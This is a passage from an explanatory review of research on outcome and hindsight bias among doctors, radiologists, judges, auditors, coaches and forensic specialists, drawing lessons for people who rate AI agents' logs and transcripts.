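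If the supervisors had needed to name a fact about the process before lowering a score, they could easily have named the omission, which was real. A fair pipeline would have to search successful runs for the same omission with equal effort. Plaum and colleagues similarly point out that hospitals that investigate only bad outcomes miss poor care that happened to end well.

Giving raters a list of specific faults to look for does not prevent outcome bias either. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues gave 37 physicians eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a case, along with a list of cognitive biases that might have affected the doctor's thinking. Half the accounts had endings that implied the diagnosis was right, and half had endings that implied it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed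 right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

These physicians, whom Zwaan and colleagues recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, had more interest in the subject than most. Yet their agreement on which biases were present was about what chance would produce, with an agreement statistic between 0.000 and 0.044. If the extra biases had been real faults that the wrong diagnosis helped to expose, the physicians should have tended to name the same ones.

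### How the outcome changes what an expert sees

The records discussed so far were short texts. Doctors also interpret traces and images, and knowing the outcome can change what they see in them. This is relevant to AI raters who have to decide whether a log line was a warning or noise.

Reif, Schott and colleagues (2016), in *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, studied recordings of babies' heart rates during labour, which doctors and midwives use to detect a lack of oxygen. First, 123 professionals read 42 real recordings without knowing how the babies had fared. Two months later, 93 of them read the same recordings in a different order. This time they also saw the acidity of the umbilical cord blood at birth, where a low pH is a bad sign.

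| Share of readings classed as pathological | Outcome unknown | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with a pH of 7.05 or lower | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| Babies with a pH of 7.20 or higher | 23.4% | 14.1% |
| Difference | 21.3 points | 53.4 points |

Readers who didn't know the outcome classed the worse-off babies' recordings as pathological almost twice as often as the other babies', so the recordings did contain some information. But knowing the outcome made the difference two and a half times as large. A reviewer reading these recordings afterwards would conclude that the danger had been much easier to see than it was. For the babies with the lowest pH, readers also recommended immediate action more often, in 42.1% of readings before they knew the outcome and 71.7% afterwards.

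Part of the explanation may be that knowing the outcome changes what doctors pay attention to. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, held group discussions with doctors about a letter describing a patient, and revealed halfway through whether the case had ended in suicide, homicide or no incident. After hearing of a homicide, the doctors tended to stress passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. They did not change the treatment plans they favoured, but they constructed an account of the case that explained the outcome. These are preliminary results from only ten participants.

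When a patient develops cancer, people who recheck an earlier scan that a radiologist called normal already know the outcome. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes hindsight bias as a major influence on whether they decide that the radiologist should have seen the tumour. It quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it.

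Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, simulated such a dispute. Twelve board-certified radiologists read 40 chest images, half of them abnormal, knowing only that the patients had a cough. Two weeks later they read the same images again, but this time the researchers told them that every patient had turned out to have a lung tumour six months after the image, and which lobe it was in.

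The radiologists located more of the nodules on the second reading, but they also raised more false alarms in the lobe they had been told about and fewer elsewhere. Knowing the outcome redirected their search, but their accuracy in deciding whether an image was abnormal at all did not change. A reviewer who is told where an AI agent's run went wrong may likewise find more real faults at that step but also report more false ones.

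In *The Effect of Visual Hindsight Bias on Radiologist Perception*, Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by having sixteen radiologists sharpen blurred chest images until they could find a nodule, then blur them until it disappeared. The blur levels at these two points differed significantly, and the effect was greater for nodules that were harder to see. After the researchers explained hindsight bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that a warning works.

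The blur experiment doesn't show whether the radiologists saw more or just held on to their earlier answer. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, tried to separate the two by varying the order of the images. Their 34 radiologists, who read an average of about 2,100 mammograms a year, had to say which of two kinds of abnormality each image contained, at five levels of visual noise. Some blocks of trials began with the clear images and others with the noisiest.

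On the noisiest images, the radiologists scored 0.60 if they had seen the clear versions earlier and 0.55 if they had not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement is small, and viewing order made no significant difference when averaged over all noise levels. But it suggests that prior knowledge can help an expert see something in a poor image. A reviewer with that knowledge may therefore see a finding clearly and still misjudge what the first reader could have seen.

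### Whether real reviews would go the same way

Most of these experiments used short written cases, but experts have much more information in a real review. A full file might give them enough evidence about the care to stop relying on the outcome. Van Sassen and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out the interacting causes that real diagnostic errors often have, and that supervisors normally talk to the trainee.

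Plaum and colleagues think more detail could make the bias worse. A more detailed file gives a reviewer more places to look for signs of what was coming, such as small irregularities in a heart trace that were ambiguous at the time. The heart rate recordings support this view, because the readers had the real data and knowing the outcome still changed what they found in it.

The study closest to an actual review is *Interpreting the fetal heart rate tracing* (1998). It used ten obstetric case histories, each with the course of the labour, the heart rate recording and a point at which the obstetrician had to decide how and when to deliver the baby. The researchers made a second version of each with the opposite outcome for the newborn. Thirty-six obstetricians each reviewed both versions of two cases, a month apart. When told the baby had done badly, they were more likely to see evidence of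 oxygen deprivation and to call the obstetrician's decision wrong.

So the effect does not depend on short, invented cases, but its size in practice is less certain. Real notes can be incomplete or written to protect their author, so the outcome may be evidence about care that the notes leave out. The gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes could therefore be larger in real reviews than in these experiments, with a smaller share of it due to bias. The reviewers in the experiments also had no power over anyone's career. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or harsher after a death.

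The written cases may be the better comparison for AI work, because a rater usually reads a log or a transcript, has limited time and can't question the agent afterwards.

### Whether years of practice help

None of these experiments asked people without medical training to rate the same cases. The closest they come to comparing experts with generalists is comparing more experienced doctors with less experienced ones.

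Plaum and colleagues report that years of clinical experience did not affect the bias, and that Gupta and colleagues had found the same. The evidence from Plaum's Dutch study is weaker than this suggests. The analysis used experience and outcome as separate predictors of whether a doctor called the care adequate, which can show whether experienced doctors are stricter in general but not whether the outcome sways them less. Testing that would also require a term combining experience with outcome, and the paper's list of variables has none. Two thirds of the doctors also had at least ten years of experience, so there were few beginners to compare them with.

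Other studies had similar results. Banham-Hall and Stevens found that seniority had no effect on the bias among their 93 clinicians, and the blur experiment found no significant difference between more and less experienced radiologists, although 16 people are too few to rule one out. In the heart rate study, knowing the outcome had the least influence on people with five to ten years of experience and more influence on those with over ten, according to Med Uni Graz's *Kardiotokographie* (2016), a statement from the university where the study's lead author works. The statement gives no figures for this comparison, so the difference may be small.

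By contrast, *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) found less outcome bias among more senior respondents in a survey of 181 American medical students and doctors. In one part of the survey, a friend turns down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss, and wins or loses. In the other, a patient chooses surgery, and it goes well or badly.

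On the coin tosses, students had an average bias score of 1.8 out of 12, where 0 means no bias, and attending physicians, the most senior group, averaged 0.6. On the medical cases, the averages were 1.2 and 0.3 out of 8, but the differences between the ranks just missed statistical significance.

The medical cases are hard to interpret because they weren't matched. A young woman's pacemaker operation succeeded, another woman had major complications after an operation to remove excess abdominal skin, and an elderly man's risky hip replacement went well. A doctor who rates the hip replacement above the skin operation may be responding to the outcome or may think the hip replacement was better justified. The same problem affects the finding that surgeons and anesthesiologists showed no outcome bias on the hip replacement. They rated the decision to have it 0.42 points lower than other specialists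 did on a five-point scale, perhaps because they took the risks more seriously.

The personal data were unreliable too, since more students gave their age as 56 or over than seems plausible. In the statistical model, higher rank was associated with less bias but higher age with more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience simply reduces bias.

Liaw and colleagues also found that people who showed more bias on the coin tosses tended to show more on the medical cases, with a correlation of 0.38. Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that the bias was concentrated in particular doctors, but their six scenarios give only a rough measure of each doctor's bias, so they could have missed moderate differences. An employer could select raters for low bias if such differences are real, but would gain little from doing so if the bias is spread evenly.

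Students and senior doctors differed most clearly on the coin tosses, where medical knowledge doesn't help. Liaw and colleagues suggest that doctors may learn over a career to discount outcomes, or that senior doctors may be more confident and so less willing to revise a first impression. Confidence would be the more worrying explanation in a rater, because someone who ignores outcomes out of confidence may also ignore a result that exposes a real mistake.

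## How judges, auditors and coaches rate decisions after the result

The anesthesiologists who reviewed cases of patient harm relied on their own sense of prudent practice and faced no consequences for a mistaken rating. Judges, by contrast, apply legal tests based on what someone knew at the time, auditors follow professional standards, and coaches who misjudge their players lose matches. If written rules or higher stakes protect experts from outcome bias, judges, auditors and coaches should show less of it than doctors do.

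### Judges forecast with hindsight but can rule without it

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave US federal magistrate judges a short case description. A prisoner had sued over poor medical care, although a court had already dismissed similar claims from him. The trial court dismissed the new case too and ordered him to get permission before filing any more, and he appealed. Each judge learned one of three outcomes of the appeal and then said which outcome had been most likely given the facts.

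| Ending of the appeal | Chosen as most likely by judges who were told of it | Chosen by the two groups told of another ending |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 40.4% and 27.8% |
| Penalty overturned | 51.9% | 21.1% and 11.1% |
| Milder penalty ordered | 38.6% | 20.4% and 7.4% |

If being told the outcome had no influence, the figures in the middle column would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 172%. Some of the shift may be sensible, because an appeal court's decision is evidence of how appeal courts see such cases. But this experiment measured only hindsight bias, since nobody rated the quality of a decision.

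The same three researchers examined something closer to outcome bias in a study of police searches. American police may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, a reasonable belief that the search will reveal evidence of a crime. A judge may have to assess that belief before the search, when an officer requests a warrant, or afterwards, when the defence asks the court to exclude the evidence. The legal standard is the same, but a judge who rules after the search knows what the officer found.

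Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges a hypothetical case in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* An officer outside a rock concert walks up to a parked BMW to close its window. He smells what he believes is burnt methamphetamine, based on a demonstration he attended several years earlier, and sees eye drops, a map and empty beer cans inside. One group of judges decided whether to issue a warrant. The other group read that the officer had searched the trunk and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that evening, and decided whether to admit this evidence.

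Of the 46 judges who didn't know the result, 23.9% found probable cause, compared with 27.7% of the 47 who did. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 percentage points lower to 22 points higher. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) provides stronger evidence because it covers three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. It again found similar rulings with and without knowledge of the result. Knowing the result did appear to distort the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to find something.

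Hindsight therefore changed the judges' estimates of the odds but not their rulings. In the path Baron and Hershey described, the changed estimates would also have changed how the judges ruled.

The legal standard can't fully explain what protected their rulings. It ties the judgment to what the officer knew, but negligence law does much the same by requiring courts to consider how foreseeable the harm was. Yet *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome biased judges' findings of negligence in a criminal case.

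Precedent may matter more. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges have rules of thumb for common situations, such as an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. A judge who routinely rejects such claims doesn't need to estimate a probability, so a distorted estimate doesn't affect the ruling. Judges probably have fewer such rules for negligence cases. The type of question matters too. In the 2011 experiments, judges forecast what searches would find and ruled on them, and knowing the result shifted only the forecasts.

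Another possible explanation is that a higher court may review the ruling. In the 2005 paper, Wistrich and colleagues tested seven kinds of information that judges are supposed to disregard, and five of them changed the judges' decisions. In one test, judges heard a recording in which a plaintiff admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for what he was now suing over. Of the judges who ruled that the recording was privileged, and therefore off limits, 29.2% found for the plaintiff, compared with 55.6% of judges who had not heard of the recording. The two exceptions were the car search and an illegally obtained confession, and rulings on both are likely to be appealed. Wistrich and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the pattern and say that it needs more data.

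The privileged recording shows that a rule against using information isn't enough by itself. The judges had just applied that rule correctly, but no detailed rule governed their next decision, which was whom to believe. In the car search, case law governs the decision itself.

Long practice doesn't seem to explain the protection, because experience had no significant effect on the rulings about the car search. Being asked about probable cause doesn't protect everyone either. In *Search and Reflect*, Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024) found that participants were more likely to see probable cause in a warrantless car search when they knew its outcome.

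The judges' results suggest that rating forms should use questions a rater can answer by applying a specific rule. A distorted sense of risk is less likely to affect the answer to "Did the agent have permission to delete the table?" than the answer to "Was it reasonable to delete the table?" Someone would first have to write such rules from past cases, and the rules would cover only situations that recur.

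### Auditors mark down checks that find nothing

Judges can also show outcome bias when they evaluate another profession. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson, Lowe and Reckers (1993) in which knowing the outcome significantly biased judges' evaluations of an auditor's performance. Auditors show the same bias when they evaluate each other.

An auditor checks a company's accounts for misstatements, figures made wrong by error or fraud. Professional standards require auditors to be sceptical. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, describe this scepticism as both a habit of critical analysis and an attitude that includes feelings about risk. Suppose a junior auditor notices that a shop's sales rose in December while its deliveries fell, and spends a day finding out why. The decision to investigate was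 equally good whether the shop had invented sales or was clearing old stock.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested whether the result of an investigation affects how supervisors rate the staff member who carried it out. According to Brazel's later summary, the researchers kept the staff member's judgments and actions constant and varied only whether the investigation found a misstatement. Supervisors rated the staff member significantly lower when it found a reasonable explanation instead. According to IFAC, the international federation of accountants, this happened even when the staff member had kept the supervisor informed, and even when the supervisor had approved the investigation.

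Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and got the same result, and their attempt to reduce the effect failed.

Part of the penalty may arise because supervisors who answer for the budget have a reason to dislike spending hours on a fruitless investigation. But when they rate the staff member's judgment, they should count the cost expected beforehand, which was the same whatever the investigation found.

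Ratings in the medical studies fell after a patient came to harm, but in the audit studies they fell after the good news that the accounts were in order. The supervisors were reacting to whether the check had found a problem. Someone who looks for outcome bias only in ratings of failed AI runs would therefore miss this form of it.

A cautious AI agent compares row counts, asks the user before deleting a file, or opens a backup to make sure it works, and nearly always finds everything in order. The log then records extra time and cost with no visible benefit, so the check looks like waste.

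The formula from the second section, *q* + *b*(*p* − 1/2), gives a rough estimate of how much outcome bias distorts ratings. Suppose the check finds a problem in 10% of database moves, and raters score checks that find something one point higher than checks that don't. On average, they then rate checking 0.40 points too low. An agent that skips the check has no trouble in the other 90% of moves, so raters with the same one-point gap rate skipping 0.40 points too high. If outcome-blind raters would prefer checking by less than 0.80 points, the biased ratings reverse the order, and training on them teaches the agent to skip the check.

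The distortion grows as problems get rarer, so it is largest for checks against rare disasters, which are often the checks most worth making. If the check finds something in 1% of moves, the bias is 0.98 points. If the problems that the agent missed come to light only after the rating, skipping the check looks even better.

A manager could try to correct this by rewarding justified checks that find nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested such rewards in three experiments, described by North Carolina State University (2021). The rewards could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks that contained warning signs. The researchers attribute this to auditors treating the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoiding the risk of losing it. The finding concerns human staff, and an AI agent trained with such rewards may not react the same way.

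### Coaches react to narrow defeats

*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) examines coaches' ratings of professional football players. Unlike a written case, a real match can't be given two different results, so the study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing ratings after narrow wins with ratings after narrow losses.

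Players on a team that wins by a wide margin usually played better than players on a team that loses by one, so coaches' average ratings of players should rise with the final margin. Between the narrowest loss and the narrowest win, however, the quality of play hardly changes, and a lucky bounce can decide which team wins. The ratings should therefore not jump suddenly between those two results. If they do, the size of the jump measures how much coaches respond to winning or losing itself.

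Ferguson found that coaches overreacted to negative outcomes, sharply lowering players' ratings and tripling player turnover. The practical size of that increase depends on how many players leave after a narrow win. If 1% did, 3% would leave after a narrow loss.

Averaged over many matches, players in narrow wins and narrow losses should have played about equally well. A player in a narrow loss may have made the mistake that decided the match, but narrow winners make serious mistakes too, and a goal conceded in the last minute counts the same as one conceded in the first.

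Ferguson also reports that the bias was stronger for high performers than for low performers. Similarly, a bad outcome lowered the Dutch doctors' ratings most when the care had been good. Coaches' evaluations were more biased when the objective measures they used captured less of a player's performance. The result also affected what information coaches collected afterwards. Someone rating an AI agent may likewise open different parts of a log after a failure than after a success, so raters of good and bad runs may read different evidence even when the record is complete.

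In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) examined how professional basketball coaches changed their strategy from one game to the next. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, across more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had almost identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

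The researchers also looked at how well opponents shoot free throws, which is luck that a coach can't influence. On average, a team takes 25 of these unguarded shots per game and makes 75% of them. In one game in 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 while their opponents made 22 of 24. Detroit lost by six points, but average shooting by both teams would have improved its margin by about ten.

An increase in opponents' free-throw success from 70% to 80% raised the chance that a coach changed the starting line-up for the next game by about half a percentage point. The effect is small, but the extra shots add only about two and a half points and reveal almost nothing about the coach's choices. This luck also had almost no correlation with the margins that betting markets predicted, so bettors hadn't foreseen it.

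A line-up change differs from a rating because a coach may make one to look decisive to the owners. Coaches are also judging their own strategy, while a rater judges someone else's work. Ferguson's study is closer to a rating pipeline on both counts, but the basketball result is better replicated. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found it again in the NBA, as well as in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. They also report that the effect has weakened over time, so coaches may have learned to avoid it.

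Experts may also give more weight to failures than to successes. Roach and Owens (2024), in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, studied fourth downs in American football, when a coach must choose between kicking the ball away and risking one more attempt to keep it. Coaches' later choices in the same game responded more to earlier failures than to earlier successes.

### Rules, stakes and real settings

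| Judgment | Written standard | Cost of a mistaken rating to the rater | Setting | Did the outcome change the judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on probable cause | Yes, with detailed case law | Reversal on appeal, but only in real cases | Hypothetical cases | No clear effect |
| Judges on negligence | Yes, but it turns on foreseeability | Reversal on appeal, but only in real cases | Experiment | Yes |
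| Audit supervisors on staff | Standards require scepticism from auditors | Little direct cost | Experiments | Yes |
| Football coaches on players | Partly, through objective measures | Worse teams and lost matches | Real matches | Yes |
| Basketball coaches on line-ups | None | Lost games | Real games | Yes |

A written standard seems to help when it settles the specific judgment the rater has to make. Auditing standards require staff to be sceptical, but a supervisor can agree with that and still feel that a particular investigation wasted a day. Law also has gaps, and the law review article *Hindsight Evidence* lists areas where legal doctrine on hindsight evidence is confused, including excessive force by police and damages that a contract fixes in advance. The comparison between fields is only suggestive, because judges differ from auditors and coaches in much more than their rules.

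Having something to lose did not protect the coaches from outcome bias. BYU, where Lefgren, Platt and Price work, reports their estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, and that no coach in the sample was immune to overreacting. A coach would struggle to notice an effect that small. An NBA team plays 82 games, and if it has an even chance in each, luck alone moves its number of wins by about 4.5 in a typical season. Raters can learn from penalties for mistaken ratings only if they can tell which ratings were mistaken.

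Employers may worsen coaches' outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) used injuries among opposing players as a measure of luck in European football and found that luck significantly affected whether clubs dismissed their managers. A manager who expects to be judged this way has a reason to react visibly to a defeat, even an unlucky one. Raters of AI work would face similar pressure if their employer scored them by whether the runs they approved succeeded.

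One doubt about the medical experiments was whether reviewers with much richer information would still rely on the outcome. The coaches in the sports studies had such information, since they watch the whole match and know their players well, but the outcome still influenced their decisions. No similar field evidence supports the encouraging result from the judges. Wistrich and colleagues point out that it may be easy to uphold a constitutional principle in a hypothetical case, and harder when the ruling would free a real defendant whom the judge knows to be guilty.

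## Whether experts are less biased than novices, and why findings conflict

Doctors, auditors and coaches all show outcome bias, but expertise could still be worth paying for if novices show more. Suppose a bad outcome lowers a database engineer's rating of an agent's steps by one point and a generalist's by two. Hiring engineers instead of generalists would then halve the bias. Researchers can detect such a difference only by comparing experts and novices on the same task, and few have done so with ratings of decision quality. Most comparisons concern hindsight bias, which is only one source of outcome bias.

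### Two meta-analyses with different answers

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and can check whether some kinds of study find larger effects than others. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 27% of people, and in some conditions would change nobody's.

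Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that hindsight bias was smaller when people were familiar with the task (described in Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage, 2003, *Hindsight bias*). They labelled the task in each study as familiar or unfamiliar to its participants, with about half the studies in each group. For example, a study in which physicians judged the probability of four diagnoses counted as familiar. After a correction for sampling error, familiarity had a correlation of 0.42 with smaller bias, a medium to large effect.

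*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19. The two meta-analyses therefore agree on the size of the bias, but they disagree about expertise, which Guilbault and colleagues found made no difference.

Their definitions of expertise differed. Guilbault and colleagues counted participants as experts if their profession made them familiar with the task. Roese and Vohs call this definition tighter than the one from 1991. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, consider it still too general because it treats physicians as experts on any diagnostic task, even though some don't diagnose patients in their daily work. Both definitions therefore reflect knowledge of the field more than practice at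 the exact task, and neither isolates training in evaluation.

Both meta-analyses also compare students and professionals across separate studies, which differ in more than their participants. Both found larger effects with almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. If researchers gave mostly almanac questions to students and mostly realistic cases to professionals, the professionals would look less biased even if expertise had no effect. Suppose *d* is 0.6 on almanac questions and 0.3 on realistic cases for both groups. If three quarters of the student studies and one quarter of the professional studies use almanac questions, the average *d* is 0.53 for students and 0.38 for professionals.

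The null result from 2004 is ambiguous too. Expertise may have no effect, or it may reduce the bias on some tasks and increase it on others, so the average effect is close to zero. Studies that compare people on the same task support the second possibility.

### When knowledge helps people remember but not imagine

In *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias*, Knoll and Arkes (2016) found that knowledge can make hindsight bias worse. In their first experiment, everyone answered questions about an essay on baseball. One group had read an essay about dogs instead, so they had to rely on what they already knew. A second group had read the baseball essay and answered as well as they could. A third group had also read it but had to answer as if they had not. The more people knew about baseball, as measured by a quiz on its rules and terminology, the harder they found it to answer as if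 they had not read the essay.

People who know the game may have learned more from the essay and so had more to set aside. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes research in which baseball experts remembered the actions in a real game better than novices did, but had no advantage with random sequences of actions. A database engineer who reads that a move ended in a disk failure probably also learns more from it than a generalist does, including which warnings usually come first and which check might have caught them.

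In the second experiment, participants ranked five topics by how expert they considered themselves and rated their feeling of knowing, the sense that they knew the answer to a question. One group then answered the questions. Another group saw the questions with the answers and estimated the probability that they would have known each answer. Both hindsight bias and the feeling of knowing were greater on topics where participants considered themselves more expert.

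In the third experiment, Knoll and Arkes manipulated people's beliefs about their own expertise. This changed neither their feeling of knowing nor the bias. They conclude that expertise increases the bias by giving people a feeling of knowing, which probably comes only from naturally acquired expertise. If so, calling raters "experts" in their instructions should not increase the bias by itself, but real knowledge might.

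Weber and colleagues try to reconcile these results with their own by saying that the researchers in the first experiment induced expertise by supplying information. But that explanation doesn't work, because the baseball quiz measured knowledge of the game's rules and terminology.

Calvillo and Rutchick (2013) reported evidence in the other direction in *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players*. In their first experiment, people who rated their own poker expertise more highly showed less hindsight bias. Their second experiment measured poker knowledge and compared two versions of the task. In the memory version, people make a judgment, learn the outcome and then try to recall their judgment. In the hypothetical version, they learn the outcome first and then say what they would have judged without knowing it. People with more poker knowledge showed less bias in the memory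 version, but knowledge made no difference in the hypothetical version. The same pattern appeared for political knowledge when people recalled their predictions for the 2012 US presidential election or said what they would have predicted.

More evidence that expertise helps comes from another memory task, in a baseball study by Gray, Beilock and Carr (2007) that Roese and Vohs single out as especially rigorous. Expert and novice players swung real bats at a simulated ball and marked on a picture of the field where they thought it would land. After an animation showed where the ball had gone, they tried to mark their original prediction again from memory. Over dozens of trials, the experts' marks shifted less towards the actual landing point than the novices' did.

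Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment by Pohl (1992) in which psychology students and researchers estimated figures such as the publication year of a well-known psychology book, then learned the correct answers. The researchers later recalled 33% of their own estimates exactly, while the students recalled 19%. An expert who remembers the original estimate doesn't have to reconstruct it, so knowing the correct answer can't distort it.

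Someone who rates a finished agent run usually has no earlier rating to remember, so their task is the hypothetical one, in which knowledge did not change the poker players' bias and increased the baseball readers' bias. The studies of recall therefore give little reason to expect that an engineer who starts reading a log at its failed ending will be less biased than a generalist who does the same.

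### Specialists who judge risk for a living

Psychiatrists and psychologists who work with offenders have to judge how likely someone is to become violent. Two studies suggest that these specialists resist hindsight bias even in the hypothetical version of the task.

LeBourgeois and colleagues (2007), whose study Weber and colleagues cite in support of their own, gave 235 American psychiatrists two short case records. In one, a man came to an emergency room with suicidal thoughts. In the other, a young man had entered hospital with thoughts of killing someone. A psychiatrist released both patients. About half the participants learned that the first man had shot himself two days later and that the second had stabbed someone to death after five days. All participants rated the risk at the time of release from 1 to 7 and were supposed to rely only on the hospital chart.

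About half of the reviewers belonged to a professional society for forensic psychiatry, which deals with legal questions. Knowing the outcome significantly raised the other psychiatrists' risk ratings in both cases, but not the society members' ratings. In the suicide case, a direct test confirmed that the outcome affected the two groups differently (*p* = 0.010). LeBourgeois and colleagues reported no such result for the violence case.

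In both cases, among reviewers who didn't know the outcome, the society's members rated the risk higher than the other psychiatrists did. Their ratings may have risen less because they started higher. The higher starting ratings could reflect better judgment, since someone who recognises a serious risk beforehand has less reason to raise their rating after learning the outcome. They could also mean that forensic psychiatrists are generally more pessimistic, perhaps because they see so many cases that ended badly.

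Weber and colleagues compared 52 novices, who were first-year psychology students in Switzerland, with 49 experts, who were psychologists and psychiatrists in Switzerland and Germany who regularly worked with adult offenders. Everyone read a short account, based on a real case, of a young man who had murdered his mother but appeared to pose a rather low risk of further violence. They then rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release from prison on a slider from 0 to 100.

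The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first received no further information. The second learned that the man had committed a violent offence after his release. The third learned the same thing but was told not to consider it, because nobody could have known it at the time of the assessment.

| Mean risk rating, from 0 to 100 | Outcome unknown | Outcome known | Outcome known, with instruction to ignore it |
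|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Forensic professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

After adjustment for gender, knowing the outcome raised novices' ratings by 22.2 points (standard error 6.0) and professionals' ratings by 5.0 points (standard error 7.6). The standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value because of chance. Only the novices' increase was statistically significant, and Weber and colleagues conclude that novices showed the bias but experts did not.

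But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't show that the groups differ. That requires a test of the difference between the two effects, which the paper doesn't report. Its figures are enough to calculate one approximately:

difference = 22.2 − 5.0 = 17.2 points

standard error = √(6.0² + 7.6²) = 9.7 points

The difference is about 1.8 standard errors (*p* ≈ 0.08). If novices and professionals were equally biased, about 8% of such studies would find a difference at least this large. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' own effect runs from about −10 to 20 points, so they may have had no bias or nearly as much as the novices.

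The study was also too small to settle the question. Even if knowing the outcome shifted novices' judgments by 22 points and professionals' judgments not at all, a study this imprecise would find a significant difference only about 63% of the time. If professionals were half as biased as novices, the study would need about six times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

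The groups differed in other ways. Four fifths of the students were younger than 26, compared with one of the 49 professionals, and more of the students were women. Of the professionals, ten had worked for two years or less, and only 19 had a formal specialisation in forensics. The study used a single case, so something peculiar to that case may have produced the result.

The third group, which was told to ignore the later offence, suggests that professionals may already have been doing so without being told. Students given this instruction had ratings only 5.9 points higher (standard error 6.2) than students who had never heard of the offence, almost the same as the 5.0-point difference for professionals who weren't given it. Professionals who were given the instruction had ratings within a point of those who didn't know the outcome, but there had been little bias to remove.

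The students without the instruction may have misunderstood the question. They learned a fact about the man that seemed highly relevant to his risk, and no one told them to ignore it. Professionals who assess offenders know that an assessment at release can't include what happened later. If this is the explanation, expertise protected the professionals by helping them understand the question, and a one-sentence instruction did the same for the other students.

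A one-sentence reminder may not always be enough to prevent hindsight bias. LeBourgeois and colleagues reminded all the psychiatrists in their study to use only the chart, yet those who weren't members of the forensic society still showed the bias. When Guilbault and colleagues pooled studies of hindsight bias, they found that attempts to reduce it did not lead to smaller effects.

The two studies make it plausible that practice at a specific kind of judgment protects people better than general knowledge of the field does. They don't establish it, because people choose their own careers, and those who are good at ignoring outcomes may be more likely to become forensic specialists.

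### How people rebuild a judgment they have forgotten

An account of how hindsight bias arises helps explain why these findings conflict. *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?* (Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2000) proposes one of the most precise, a model called RAFT (Reconstruction After Feedback with Take The Best). In this model, people who have forgotten an earlier judgment rebuild it from what they know. Learning the outcome changes that knowledge, but doesn't erase or overwrite the memory of the judgment itself.

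Take The Best is a simple rule for choosing between two options. Suppose an engineer has to predict which of two disks will fail first and checks three signs of trouble, starting with the most reliable. If only one disk shows the first sign, the engineer picks that disk and stops. Otherwise the engineer moves on to the next sign.

| Sign of an early failure, most reliable first | Disk A, before | Disk B, before | Disk A, after | Disk B, after |
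|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past read errors | unknown | no | yes (inferred) | no |
| High temperature | no | no | no | no |
| More than five years old | no | yes | no | yes |

Before the outcome, neither disk is known to have had read errors and neither runs hot, so the engineer goes by age and picks disk B. Then disk A fails. A month later, the engineer can't remember the prediction and works through the signs again. Disks that fail have often had read errors, so it now seems to the engineer that disk A must have had some. Read errors are the first sign, so the engineer goes by them and sincerely remembers having picked disk A.

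If an engineer had checked disk A at the start and found no read errors, there would be no gap in their knowledge for the outcome to fill. They would work through the signs again and arrive at disk B, their original prediction. In RAFT, knowledge protects people because it leaves fewer such gaps.

Hertwig and colleagues tested this idea with computer simulations. Simulated people judged which of two German cities was larger, using eight clues such as whether the city had a major-league football team. Their knowledge of the facts about the cities ranged from 30% to 100%. After learning the right answer, each person filled in some of the missing facts to match it and then chose again.

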